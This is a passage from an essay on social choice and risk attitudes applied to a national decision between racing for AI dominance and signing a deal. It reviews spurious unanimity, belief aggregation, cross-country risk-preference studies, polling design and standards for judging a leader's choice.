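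Mongin gives an algebraic proof in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, but a nation of two people is enough to show the idea. Ann thinks the nation has a 90% chance of winning, and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. They still agree about coin tosses, so the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem applies to whole policies. The nation's value for a policy must be *a* times Ann's expected utility plus *b* times Bob's, where each expected utility is calculated with that person's own probabilities.

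Suppose a prize is worth 1 to Ann, whoever wins the race, and nothing to Bob. If Ann is certain to get the prize, the nation values this at *a*. A promise to give her the prize only if the nation wins is worth 0.9 to her, so the nation must value the promise at 0.9*a*. But the nation also follows expected utility, so it must value the promise at *a* times the probability it assigns to victory. Unless *a* is zero, that probability is 90%. By the same reasoning, a prize for Bob gives a probability of 50% unless *b* is zero. The nation cannot have both probabilities, so it must give either Ann or Bob no weight.

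The same argument applies to millions of people if each can receive a prize that matters to nobody else. In that case, only citizens who share the nation's probabilities can have any weight. The argument is weaker if the nation considers only a few outcomes that everyone shares, such as dominance, stalemate and the deal. Suppose supporters and opponents of dominance were each evenly split between the 90% and 10% estimates. Averaging would respect every unanimous preference over those outcomes, because people's expectations would be unrelated to their hopes. In the original example, everyone expects what they want. A government can't rely on this exception if wishful thinking is common in its country.

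### Two duellists and two governments

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel, although their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. If both thought the odds were even, each would value the duel at −2 and neither would fight.

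Governments can make the same mistake. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident of winning. In the Forethought example, countries that agree about the odds can always find a division of the 10,000 units that both prefer to the race. But if each is 95% sure of winning, each demands at least 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both. The same happens if the United States is 99% sure of winning and China is more than about 74% sure. The countries race in these cases even though both have logarithmic utility, which makes them strongly averse to risk about resources.

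### Restricting the Pareto principle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. They apply the Pareto principle only to gambles for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all citizens are indifferent between two such gambles, the nation must be indifferent too.

This weaker principle is enough to determine the form of the nation's beliefs as well as its values. Suppose every citizen gives some event a 50% chance. They are then all indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't. The nation must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that if events can be divided finely enough, the nation's probability for any event must be a weighted average of the citizens' probabilities. Its utility must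 be a weighted sum of theirs, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The restricted principle does not specify the weights, but in the example the choice matters little. If supporters of dominance have the same weight in the nation's beliefs as in its values, the nation prefers the deal to the race unless that weight is above 93% or below 7%, in which case it nearly copies one side. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also see a political benefit in their theorem, because if nobody could combine citizens' preferences, a president might feel free to ignore everyone outside the winning majority.

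Mongin had considered a similar restriction in 1997 and objected that even unanimous beliefs can mislead. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Someone then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, meaning zero or two. A person who drew a white ball puts the chance at 10%, since the other person must also have drawn white, while a person who drew a black ball puts it at 90%. If both answer that an even number is unlikely, a listener can work out that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even. A listener who averaged their probabilities would instead put the chance at 10%.

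Two intelligence agencies could likewise each conclude from their own secret evidence that the rival is unlikely to win, even though the combined evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. A government therefore has reason to have its experts compare their evidence before it averages their estimates.

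Averaging also has the problem that the result depends on whether the nation averages before or after it takes news into account. Suppose half the nation puts the chance of victory at 90% and the other half at 10%, and news arrives that is nine times as likely if the nation is going to win as if it is going to lose. If the nation averages first, it starts at 50% and should move to 90%. If each half updates first, they move to 98.8% and 50%, which average only 74%.

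Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this inconsistency only by combining its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. Here, geometric averaging means multiplying the two halves' odds and taking the square root. Before the news, odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to even odds. After it, odds of 81 to 1 and 1 to 1 combine to 9 to 1, or 90%, which is what the nation should believe after updating its even odds on the news.

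### Whether overruling everyone is paternalistic

If the nation in the example chose the deal, it would overrule every citizen based on a 50% estimate that none of them accepts. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) explains the economic intuition against such interference. If Ann and Bob choose to trade, we can infer that both prefer the trade, so we seem to have no reason to stop them.

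Mongin replies in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that people may be sovereign over their values but not over facts, because evidence can show that a factual judgement is wrong, whoever makes it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler make the same point with two trades. Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, so they exchange fruit and both are better off. Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year, because she thinks the chance is two-thirds and he thinks it is one-third. An observer has no reason to correct anyone's taste in fruit, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about the odds.

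Gayer and colleagues accept some trades between people with different beliefs. A change passes their test if there is a single belief that, if everyone held it, would make everyone prefer the change. In one example, an entrepreneur who thinks her company has a 90% chance of success sells half of the profit to an investor who thinks it has a 30% chance. The sale passes because the investor would want it at any chance above about 18%, and the entrepreneur at any chance above zero. The two are sharing a risk, not just betting against each other. The sale also passes a stricter test that Gayer and colleagues consider, under which each person's actual beliefs must imply that the change is good for everyone.

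These tests favour the deal over the race. Suppose the United States gives itself a 70% chance of winning and China gives itself 60%. An even split is better for both countries by either one's estimate, so it passes both tests. With logarithmic utility, the race cannot pass both. Both countries prefer the race to an even split only if each thinks its own chance is above 92%, and no single estimate can put both chances that high. When two such countries both want to race, at least one of them is making a mistake by its own standards.

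The charge of paternalism has less force against Mongin than it first appears, because he says only that spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to agree, not that the observer should choose the opposite of what everyone wants. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise do not argue against the duel taking place. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, which concerns decisions that citizens make together. A unanimous vote for the race could authorize a government to race even if the vote revealed no coherent national preference.

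A more serious difficulty is that people's values often depend on their factual beliefs. Mongin points out that people consider a hole in the ozone layer bad because of what they have learned from scientists about its effects. Supporters of dominance may value it at 1 because they expect their government to use it kindly, and opponents may value it at 0 because they expect tyranny. If so, a nation that gives weight to both values is still averaging incompatible predictions. Evidence about how governments use unchecked power could then bring the values closer together.

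Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose a deal would certainly share wealth with the rival and slow down AI. Some citizens want the slower pace and put up with the sharing, while others do the reverse. On Mongin's view, their shared support for the deal gives no reason to sign it. This view goes too far, since it would discredit most political compromises. These citizens know what they will get and will still be glad of it afterwards, whereas the duellists cannot both be glad they fought. Mongin's argument is much stronger when people disagree about facts.

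Some people can give only a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 80%. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue that spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone has the same set of possible probabilities. Getting citizens to agree on a range would therefore not always prevent it.

### Optimism that looks like risk tolerance

An observer also cannot infer a nation's risk attitude from its decision to race alone. Even a risk-averse country will race if it is confident enough of winning, so the decision could come from a cautious country that is confident or a bold one that thinks the odds are nearly even.

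Knowing the average belief doesn't solve this. In the nation where 60% of citizens put the chance of winning at 95% and the rest put it at 20%, a pollster would find an average estimate of 65% and then see the majority vote for the race. If the pollster treats the nation as one person with that estimate, its coefficient of relative risk aversion appears to be below about 0.38, even though every citizen's coefficient is 1. The majority voted for the race because they put the chance of winning at 95%, not 65%.

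An observer could separate a citizen's estimate of the odds from their attitude to risk by offering more choices. For example, the observer could ask whether the citizen would rather receive a prize if their country wins the race or the same prize if a spin of a wheel succeeds, which has a 70% chance. Changing the wheel's odds until the citizen is indifferent would reveal their estimate of their country's chance of winning. Gambles on the wheel alone would then reveal their attitude to risk, because everyone agrees on the wheel's odds.

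This method works only if the prize is worth as much after a defeat as after a victory. Suppose a citizen thinks the odds are even but expects money to be twice as useful after a victory, since a foreign power might confiscate it after a defeat. That citizen makes the same bets on the race as someone who thinks victory has a two-thirds chance and expects money to be equally useful either way. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that if utility can depend freely on which event occurs, the conflict between expected utility and the Pareto principle disappears. But choices then no longer determine anyone's probabilities, so observers have to find them another way.

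Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler note that asking people directly about their beliefs can be simpler than watching them bet on events decades away. A government in the middle of a race would give less reliable answers, because it has reasons to sound confident to its rival and its voters whatever it believes.

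## Measured risk attitudes of populations, groups and voters on AI

People's risk attitudes are hard to infer from their views on the race, because people disagree about the odds. Researchers avoid this problem by offering people gambles with stated odds, such as a coin toss. They have done this in many countries, and the results show how much the citizens of one nation resemble one another in their risk attitudes.

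### Differences within and between countries

The largest study of this kind is the Global Preference Survey. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, used the 2012 Gallup World Poll to question about 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. The samples were nationally representative, with about 1,000 people in a typical country and 2,574 in China.

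Each person imagined choosing between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. People who chose the gamble got a higher sure payment in the next question, and people who chose the sure payment got a lower one. After five questions, the researchers had a narrow range for each person's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that person would value as much as the gamble. They also asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and gave the two measures roughly equal weight. The researchers had picked these questions and weights because the combination predicted choices well in earlier experiments with real money. They scaled the survey's hypothetical sums to each country's median household income.

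Differences between countries account for 9.0% of the variation in risk taking, and differences among people in the same country account for the other 91%. Some of the variation within countries is noise, since a person may answer differently on another day, so the true share for countries is higher. Falk and colleagues calculate that it would be 15% to 18% if people answer as consistently as researchers usually find for such questions, and 27% on a very conservative estimate of that consistency.

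The researchers compared average risk taking in every pair of countries and found a statistically significant difference in 78% of the pairs. But in large samples, a difference can be statistically significant and still reveal little about individuals. The United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.15 standard deviations above the world mean, while 13 countries in South and East Asia averaged 0.10 below it. (A standard deviation measures how widely individuals are spread around their average.) If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person from a country at the higher average is more willing to take risks than a random person from a country at the lower one only about 57% of the time, or 61% if half the measured variation is noise. Women were more cautious than men by 0.17 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than the gap of 0.25 between these two groups of countries.

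In 2011 and 2012, Vieider, Lefebvre and colleagues ran experiments with real money on 2,939 students in 30 countries, reported in *Common Components of Risk and Uncertainty Attitudes Across Contexts and Domains*. The students chose between each of 44 gambles and a range of sure amounts. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid out the result, which could be up to about €44, adjusted for local prices.

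Students in Western countries other than the United Kingdom were risk-averse on average, while those in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Peru were risk-seeking. Vieider and colleagues suggest that the United Kingdom may have differed because most of the 80 students there had parents from Pakistan or India. A national average from such a small sample can depend heavily on who takes part.

l'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, used the same experiments to study how people treat probabilities. In every country, students acted as if small chances of winning were larger than they really were and large chances were smaller. The table shows the weight that male students in three countries gave to different chances of winning, calculated from the estimates in l'Haridon and Vieider's supplement to *All over the map* (2019).

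| Stated chance of winning | Weight for Americans | Weight for Chinese | Weight for Ethiopians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 17% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| 90% | 84% | 83% | 83% |

The Ethiopians were much more willing than the Americans to take risks when they were unlikely to win, and about as cautious when they were likely to win. Which country is more cautious can therefore depend on the odds. This matters for an AI race because a country's chance of winning could be anywhere from slight to overwhelming.

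Again, most of the variation was within countries. A student's country explained 13.3% of the variation in general pessimism about gains, 6.4% of the variation in the same measure for losses, and more than 30% of the variation in how sharply students distinguished between different probabilities. Adding individual characteristics such as sex, age, height, grades and field of study explained little more, so most of the variation in students' risk attitudes remained unexplained.

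These studies show that researchers can measure a nation's average risk attitude. But attitudes vary widely within the population, and the average need not match the attitude of a representative agent, as the earlier example of a logarithmic and a square-root citizen showed.

### Richer people and richer countries

Vieider and colleagues found that students from richer countries were more cautious than those from poorer countries, whereas most studies within a single country find that richer people are more willing to take risks. They call this a "risk–income paradox". They doubt that the difference between countries arises because only wealthy families in poor countries send their children to university. L'Haridon and Vieider report that, in a later experiment, a representative sample of rural Ethiopians had similar risk attitudes to the Ethiopian students and were more willing to take risks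 than the Western students.

The paradox makes it hard to predict how a nation's attitude would change if AI made it much richer. The pattern among individuals suggests that citizens would become bolder, while the pattern among countries suggests more caution. Neither shows what would happen to a country that became a thousand times richer within a few years. The link with national income is also uncertain. Another analysis, using Global Preference Survey data, found that risk taking was much more weakly related to income than to the genetic diversity of a country's population. L'Haridon and Vieider found the reverse, and suspect that questions about people's willingness to take risks measure more than their attitude to gambles with known odds.

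### The United States and China

A large difference in risk attitude between Chinese and Americans could affect which deals each side would accept. Hsee and Weber (1999), in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to make hypothetical choices between sure payments and coin tosses. In one set of questions, the toss paid $2,000 or nothing and the sure payment ranged from $400 to $1,600. The Chinese students saw the same numbers in yuan, because interviews suggested that a yuan was worth about as much to a student in Shanghai as a dollar was to one in Chicago.

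The Chinese students were more willing to take risks than the Americans. On average, the Americans valued the toss at roughly $600 and the Chinese students at roughly 810 yuan, compared with an average payout of 1,000 in either currency. The Chinese students were also more willing to gamble over fines. Yet when Hsee and Weber asked the students to predict how others would choose, both groups expected Americans to take more risks. The researchers concluded that people rely on national stereotypes to make such predictions.

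A mistake of this kind could ruin a negotiation. At even odds in the Forethought example, a country with logarithmic utility would settle for just over 100 units, while one with square-root utility would hold out for about 2,550. If American negotiators believed that China had logarithmic utility when it had square-root utility, they might make an offer they thought was generous but that China considered worse than racing.

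A second study suggested that the Chinese students were not bolder about everything. Hsee and Weber gave 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai three kinds of choice:

- A savings account with a fixed return, or shares that would return either 0% or 8%.
- An essay on a safe topic with a known mark, or one on a provocative topic that would get either 60 or 100.
- A drug that would shorten a headache by a fixed number of days, or one that would shorten it by either 0 or 8 days.

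On a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 4, the Chinese students scored 2.63 for the investment and the Americans 2.26. For the essay, the Chinese students scored 2.42 and the Americans 2.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored 2.36 for the drug.

Hsee and Weber explain this pattern with their "cushion hypothesis", which holds that people in a collectivist society such as China can take more financial risks because their relatives will help them if things go badly. Relatives can't do much about a bad mark or the wrong medicine. The Chinese students said they could ask an average of 6.47 family members for financial help, compared with 3.41 for the Americans. The two groups reported almost the same numbers for emotional support. After the researchers accounted for financial help, the difference between the two nationalities in the investment choice was no longer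 statistically significant.

If the cushion hypothesis is right, people's willingness to take risks with investments is weak evidence of their willingness to take risks in an AI race. When someone loses money on shares, relatives can help because their own savings are intact. But a national defeat could ruin the whole family at once, leaving no one able to help.

### Further evidence on the two countries

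Other studies have also found the Chinese bolder about money. Fan and Xiao's *A Cross-Cultural Study in Risk Tolerance* compared 470 Chinese workers with 2,671 Americans and found that the Chinese were more tolerant of financial risk in both attitude and behaviour. Weber and Hsee's *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception* asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for risky financial options. The Chinese were again less cautious than the Americans, but this seemed to be because they saw the options as less risky, not because they were more willing to accept a given level of perceived risk. If so, Americans and Chinese who saw an AI race as equally dangerous might be equally willing to enter it.

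*Risk Preferences in China* (Haering and Heinrich, 2017) concluded that the evidence for a greater willingness to take risks among Chinese people was less clear-cut in experiments that paid people according to their choices than in unpaid surveys. The paid experiments in 30 countries included 204 Chinese students and 97 Americans. L'Haridon and Vieider estimated that an American man would value a 50% chance of €20 at about €9.13, and a Chinese man at about €9.61.

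The explanation for the difference is also disputed. *Rice culture and the cushion hypothesis* (Chew, Ebstein and Lu, 2023) tested that hypothesis within China. Growing rice requires neighbours to cooperate more than growing wheat does, and some psychologists think this has left southern China with a more interdependent culture than the north. The researchers therefore expected people from rice-growing provinces to take more risks. They gave 1,213 Han Chinese students in Beijing a series of gambles and paid them 320 yuan on average.

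The students from rice-growing provinces took more risks in several tasks, but the effect was small. In one task, students chose between an even chance of 240 yuan and ten sure amounts. The predicted difference between students from a province that grew only rice and those from one that grew none was about three quarters of a step on the ten-step list. The results were weaker in two of the five tasks that involved moderate chances of a gain. Chew and colleagues had also expected an effect for a small chance of a loss, but found no significant one.

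l'Haridon and Vieider found little support for cultural explanations. They asked students in all 30 countries how far they agreed with statements such as "Individuals should sacrifice self-interest for the group that they belong to". The answers had almost no connection with risk attitudes. They also point out that differences in income per person, instead of culture, could explain what Weber and Hsee found in their comparison of four countries. If so, the gap between the Chinese and the Americans may have shrunk as China has become richer.

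Average risk attitudes in China and the United States are close, the direction of the difference may depend on the task, and attitudes vary widely within both countries. This evidence doesn't justify treating either country as bold and the other as cautious.

### From €20 to the future of a country

Even a perfect measurement of how people choose between small gambles would not show how they would choose between the race and the deal, because the stakes there are far larger. l'Haridon and Vieider's gambles involve no more than about €30, so they assume in their main analysis that utility rises in a straight line with money. They attribute all caution to how people weigh probabilities and to people's tendency to dislike losses more than they like gains. They note that the curvature of utility is clearly important when the stakes are large, and the argument for the deal depends on that curvature.

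We can still calculate a utility curve for the American men who valued a 50% chance of €20 at €9.13 if we assume that they considered only the prize and had constant relative risk aversion. Their coefficient would then be about 0.12, which is close to risk-neutral. A country with this coefficient would refuse an even split in the Forethought example once its chance of winning passed 54%.

Now suppose each of these men had €10,000 in savings and judged the gamble by its effect on his total wealth. The gamble could change that wealth by only a tiny fraction, so his reluctance to take it would imply extreme caution, with a coefficient of about 175. A country with this coefficient would prefer the deal unless it was practically certain to win.

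The same choice therefore supports almost any conclusion about the race, depending on what we assume people had in mind. The Forethought example uses a coefficient of 1, which lies between these two extremes, but the experiments do not show that 1 is the right value.

The experiments' findings on how people weigh probabilities might be safer to carry over. A person with logarithmic utility who weighed probabilities accurately would refuse the even split only if the chance of winning was above 92%. With the American men's weights, that threshold would rise to about 96%, and with the Chinese men's to about 97%, because both groups treat a good chance of winning as worse than it is, which makes a guaranteed share more attractive. The difference between the two countries is tiny compared with the effect of changing the utility curve. With square-root utility and no distortion of probabilities,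 the threshold is 70%.

### Decisions in small groups

Cabinets, committees and party leaders, rather than individual citizens, usually decide on war, treaties and technology policy. They do so after discussion, and a group may choose differently from how its members would choose alone.

In *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, Shupp and Williams (2008) compared the values that individuals and three-person groups placed on lotteries. The groups differed less from one another than the individuals did. On average, they were more cautious than individuals when the risk was high, but tended to be bolder when it was low. A cabinet that behaved this way would be more likely than its members individually to reject a race at poor odds and to accept one at good odds.

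Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How Individual Preferences Are Aggregated in Groups*, studied whose preferences prevail when a group freely discusses a choice between lotteries. The median member had a strong influence on the decision, and members close to the median had more influence than those at the extremes. Discussion also changed people's minds, and in later decisions they tended to move towards what their previous group had chosen, especially if their own preferences had been extreme.

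The experiments give some support to the idea that a group can have a risk attitude close to that of its median member, as a majority of voters does when victory, the deal and defeat are the only outcomes. They also suggest that the group's attitude results partly from discussion. But hundreds of millions of citizens can't hear one another's reasons and bargain until they agree, as people in a small group can, so the experiments are better evidence about a cabinet than about the nation it governs.

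### What voters' opinions about AI can reveal

A poll on AI can measure something closer to the national choice than a question about a coin toss can, but only if it asks people to choose between the race and the deal. Opinions about pace, such as the view that AI is developing too fast, don't show which of the two a person prefers. A person may want slower development everywhere and still want their own country to race if its rival will not slow down. Someone else may be happy with the current pace and want a deal to make development safer.

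The choice of options also affects a poll's result. In the earlier example of a nation of hawks, dealmakers and abstainers, a newspaper could truthfully report a majority for stopping AI, for racing or for an agreement, depending on which two options the pollster asked people to compare.

Questions about risk attitudes are sensitive to wording too. When Vieider and colleagues asked students how willing they were to take risks "in general", the average answer in most countries was on the risk-taking side of the scale. When they asked the same students about financial matters, it was on the cautious side in most countries. Students' answers were also only weakly related to what they did with real money. In the average country, the correlation between answers to the general question and choices involving gains was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.14 in China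 and slightly below zero in the United States. An American who tells a pollster that they like taking risks may therefore be no more likely than anyone else to choose a gamble.

Pollsters could adapt the method of the Global Preference Survey to the choice between the race and the deal. They would describe what the country would have after a victory, after a defeat and under the deal, then ask people to choose between the deal and a race with an even chance of winning. People who chose the deal would next be offered better odds in the race, and people who chose the race would be offered worse ones. Five such questions could identify the lowest chance of winning at which a person would prefer the race to within about three percentage points.

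The pollsters would need to state the odds in each question, because an optimist could otherwise look like someone who enjoys risk. They could ask separately what people thought the real odds were. They would also need to say how reliable the deal was, because distrust of it could make people seem more willing to take risks than they are. If a person with logarithmic utility privately thought the deal had a 10% chance of collapsing and leaving their country defeated, their threshold in the Forethought example would fall from 92% to 83%.

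People would also have to know what they stood to gain or lose. Otherwise, differences between young and old or rich and poor voters could reflect different guesses about who would get the wealth rather than different attitudes to risk. A poll that left this open would show which option voters preferred given their own expectations, which is useful for predicting a vote. Pollsters would come closer to measuring risk attitudes if they specified each person's gains and losses, but the answers would then be about a hypothetical distribution of the gains.

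The pollsters should publish the full range of thresholds as well as the average, because the average doesn't show when a majority would prefer the race. In the nation of owners, wage earners and exposed citizens, the average threshold is 55%, but a majority prefers the race once the chance of winning passes 42%.

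## What a leader can respect or betray

A leader who polled every citizen's threshold would learn what each citizen wanted, but not what the nation wanted when they disagreed. In the nation of owners, wage earners and exposed citizens, a leader who races at even odds pleases the first two groups and endangers the third. The exposed citizens might say that the leader gambled against the nation's wishes. To support the charge, they need a standard that favours the deal in this case, but that standard need not rank every possible gamble, as a national utility function would.

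### Three meanings of the national interest

Leaders usually defend such decisions by appealing to the national interest. In *Domestic Politics and Social Choice*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase: an objective interest of the state, the choice of an elite, or an aggregate of citizens' preferences.

A state has an objective interest whether or not anyone recognises it. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power, say it is survival, while liberals tend to say it is economic well-being. These two interests can conflict. Suppose a country has a 95% chance of winning the race and the deal is certain to hold. A government that cares only about avoiding domination should take the deal, while one that cares only about the logarithm of its resources should race. A leader who neglects an objective interest may do the country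 great harm, but goes against the nation's wishes only if citizens share that interest.

If the national interest is whatever an elite chooses, a leader can betray only the elite. In a three-group nation run by the owners, for example, racing would be in the national interest whenever the chance of winning was above 42%.

Accusing a leader of betrayal makes sense only under the remaining meaning, in which a nation's risk attitude is an aggregate of what its citizens want. Slantchev thinks only individuals can supply the preferences: "States do not have preferences, people do." But the theorems of Harsanyi and Arrow constrain how those preferences can be combined.

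### The groups behind a state's preferences

Andrew Moravcsik (1997) argues in *Taking Preferences Seriously* that a state is an institution that coalitions of social groups capture and recapture, not an actor in its own right. In his view, officials define the state's preferences from the interests of the groups it represents. Every government represents some groups more fully than others, and most fall somewhere between serving an elite and serving everyone.

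Moravcsik separates a state's preferences from its strategies. Its preferences rank outcomes such as dominance, shared wealth and subordination, while the race and the deal are strategies for getting the outcomes it prefers. A government that switches from the deal to the race because its chance of winning has risen from 40% to 95% has changed only its strategy. But if it switches because a new coalition values dominance more, its preferences have changed, and citizens outside the coalition have more reason to object.

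Moravcsik also assumes that most people are risk-averse, at least when they have something to lose, so his theory predicts that a government that represents its society evenly is less likely to adopt policies that endanger large numbers of people. If a narrow group controls the government, it can keep the gains and pass the risks to others. As evidence, Moravcsik notes that the aggressors in modern great-power wars tended to be extreme risk-takers, well protected from the consequences of war, or both. Most of the leaders who started such wars in the twentieth century lost them.

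The three-group nation is a reason not to rely on this prediction. Every citizen there has an equal vote, yet the nation races at even odds because the worst losses fall on a third of the population. Moravcsik's claim is strongest for policies that impose extremely large losses on most people, and he accepts that elites sometimes represent a society's long-term preferences better than broad opinion does.

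Moravcsik's theory also explains what states do without prescribing what they should do. A leader who served only the owners would be following the state's preferences as he defines them. Any objection from the exposed citizens would have to be to the state's choice of whom to represent.

### When every citizen prefers the other option

Unanimity is the hardest standard to dispute. A leader fails the nation by choosing one option when every citizen prefers the other. In the three-group nation, this rules out racing when the chance of winning is below 28%, since every citizen, including the owners, then prefers the deal. It also rules out taking the deal when the chance is above 94%.

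Between 28% and 94%, there is no unanimous verdict. In a country of hundreds of millions, there would hardly ever be one, because a single dissenter can prevent it.

Unanimity can also be spurious, as it was when supporters and opponents of dominance all preferred the race because they expected opposite results. A leader who chose the deal would owe these citizens an explanation, but calling the choice a betrayal would be harsh.

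### Agreement across weights

At even odds, citizens don't all prefer the same option, but exposed citizens can argue for the deal by appealing to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Compared with the race, the deal changes an owner's logarithmic utility by −0.046, a wage earner's by −0.079 and an exposed citizen's by +1.778. The weighted sum of these changes is positive whenever exposed citizens have more than about 4.3% of the total weight, even if wage earners, who lose the most, have all the rest. Exposed citizens are a third of the population, so a weight below 4.3% would be hard to justify.

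People who disagree about the right welfare weights can therefore still agree on the deal. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea around 1970. One option ranks above another only if it is better under every set of weights in a reasonable range. Otherwise, the two are unranked.

Suppose everyone accepts that each group should have at least a fifth of the total weight. Then the deal is better under every permitted set of weights if the chance of winning is below 75%, and the race is better under every permitted set if the chance is above 90%. Between 75% and 90%, which option is better depends on the weights. By this standard, a leader who races at even odds wrongs the exposed citizens by giving their losses almost no weight. The owners and wage earners have no complaint, since they got the option they preferred.

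The standard still depends on how we compare one person's utility with another's. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Karni and Weymark defend, exposed citizens may need as much as 34% of the weight for the deal to beat the race. A leader could therefore justify the race by arguing for that scale.

### Gains that could pay for the losses

Exposed citizens could also point out that they gain enough from the deal to pay the other groups to accept it. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a compensation test, which counts a change as an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay.

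If the payments are made, everyone prefers the deal, and the test adds nothing to unanimity. If they aren't, a wage earner gets 5 units instead of a gamble worth 6, and isn't helped by the fact that someone could have made up the difference. The test also ignores how much people need the money. It would approve a policy that gave 3 units to an owner with 9,000 and took 2 from a wage earner with 5.

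The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can give contradictory results. This happens in the three-group nation if the chance of winning is 70%. Without transfers, the race is worth about 13,195 units to an owner, 7 to a wage earner and 631 to an exposed citizen, or 13,833 in total. The deal provides 15,005, enough to give everyone more than the race is worth to them, so it counts as an improvement on the race. But if the nation shared the results of the race efficiently, the race would be worth about 17,531 in total. That is enough to give everyone more than they would have under the deal, so the race also counts as an improvement on the deal.

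At even odds there is no such contradiction, and a leader who races wastes a gain the whole nation could have shared. This wrongs the exposed citizens most clearly, since they would have paid for the deal. A leader who promises compensation, signs the deal and then withholds the money wrongs the owners and wage earners. If nobody promised them anything, they can say the deal is bad for them, but not that the leader betrayed them.

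### Mandates and votes

A constitution can settle the dispute by specifying who decides. If it gives the decision to the legislature and the legislature votes for the deal, a leader who races anyway usurps the legislature's authority. This wrongs everyone with a right to be represented in the decision, including hawks who like the result.

An election promise binds a leader less strongly. A candidate who promises the deal may win because of their positions on taxes or immigration, so the victory is weak evidence that voters want the deal. Breaking the promise still wrongs the people who relied on it when they voted.

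In the three-group nation, a majority votes for the race at even odds of winning, so the procedural standard conflicts with the standard of agreement across weights. The table shows what each standard favours as the chance of winning rises.

| Chance of winning | Unanimity | Agreement across weights (at least a fifth for each group) | Compensation test | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Deal | Deal | Deal | Deal |
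| 50% | No verdict | Deal | Deal | Race |
| 70% | No verdict | Deal | Contradictory | Race |
| 92% | No verdict | Race | Race | Race |

At 50%, someone can accuse the leader of betrayal whatever the leader does. The exposed citizens can say that the race sacrifices them, and the majority can say that the deal overrides its vote. A leader can answer one complaint without answering the other. For example, a leader could hold the vote, follow it, and use some of the owners' gains to protect the exposed citizens against defeat.

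A vote gives a leader authority only if the leader is honest about the odds. Suppose the chance of winning is 25% according to secret intelligence, but the leader tells voters it is 50%, and two thirds of them vote for the race. If every voter would have preferred the deal had they known the truth, the leader has failed the nation by the strictest standard available, despite winning the vote.

When majority preferences form a cycle, a leader can also influence the result by choosing the order of the votes, as Slantchev illustrates with President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who stand to gain personally from their country's dominance have a motive to use such methods.

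### States with attitudes of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can have beliefs, goals and preferences of its own. Their case relies on a problem called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to race. All three agree that the country should race only if the rival would break a deal and the country would probably win.

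| | Would the rival break a deal? | Would the country probably win? | Should it race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for racing, and a majority also rejects racing. If the committee follows the majority on whether to race, it cannot explain its decision by its own findings. If it instead follows the majority on each reason, it must race even though two of its three members oppose it.

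List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members alike and settles every question by the same formula.

A group that has to act consistently over time must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. The committee's view still depends on what its members think about all the questions taken together, so List and Pettit don't think this requires a mysterious group mind. But nobody could work out that view from the members' opinions on the race alone, and an organisation's behaviour is often easier to predict if we treat it as an agent with its own attitudes.

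A state could have a risk attitude in this sense if, for example, its laws and military doctrine committed it to refusing any gamble on its independence with less than a 95% chance of success. If a leader ignored that commitment, it would be reasonable to say the leader had acted against the state's attitude, even if no poll had found the same attitude among citizens.

But such an attitude may not have much authority over citizens. Suppose the committee adds a third condition for racing, that the risk of a serious accident is low, and each member rejects a different condition. Two of the three members then accept each condition, so a committee that votes on the conditions separately will race, although all three members oppose racing. List and Pettit's argument makes sense of the claim that a state wants to race, but a leader who acts on that want could still wrong every citizen.

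### Choosing for people whose attitudes differ or are unknown

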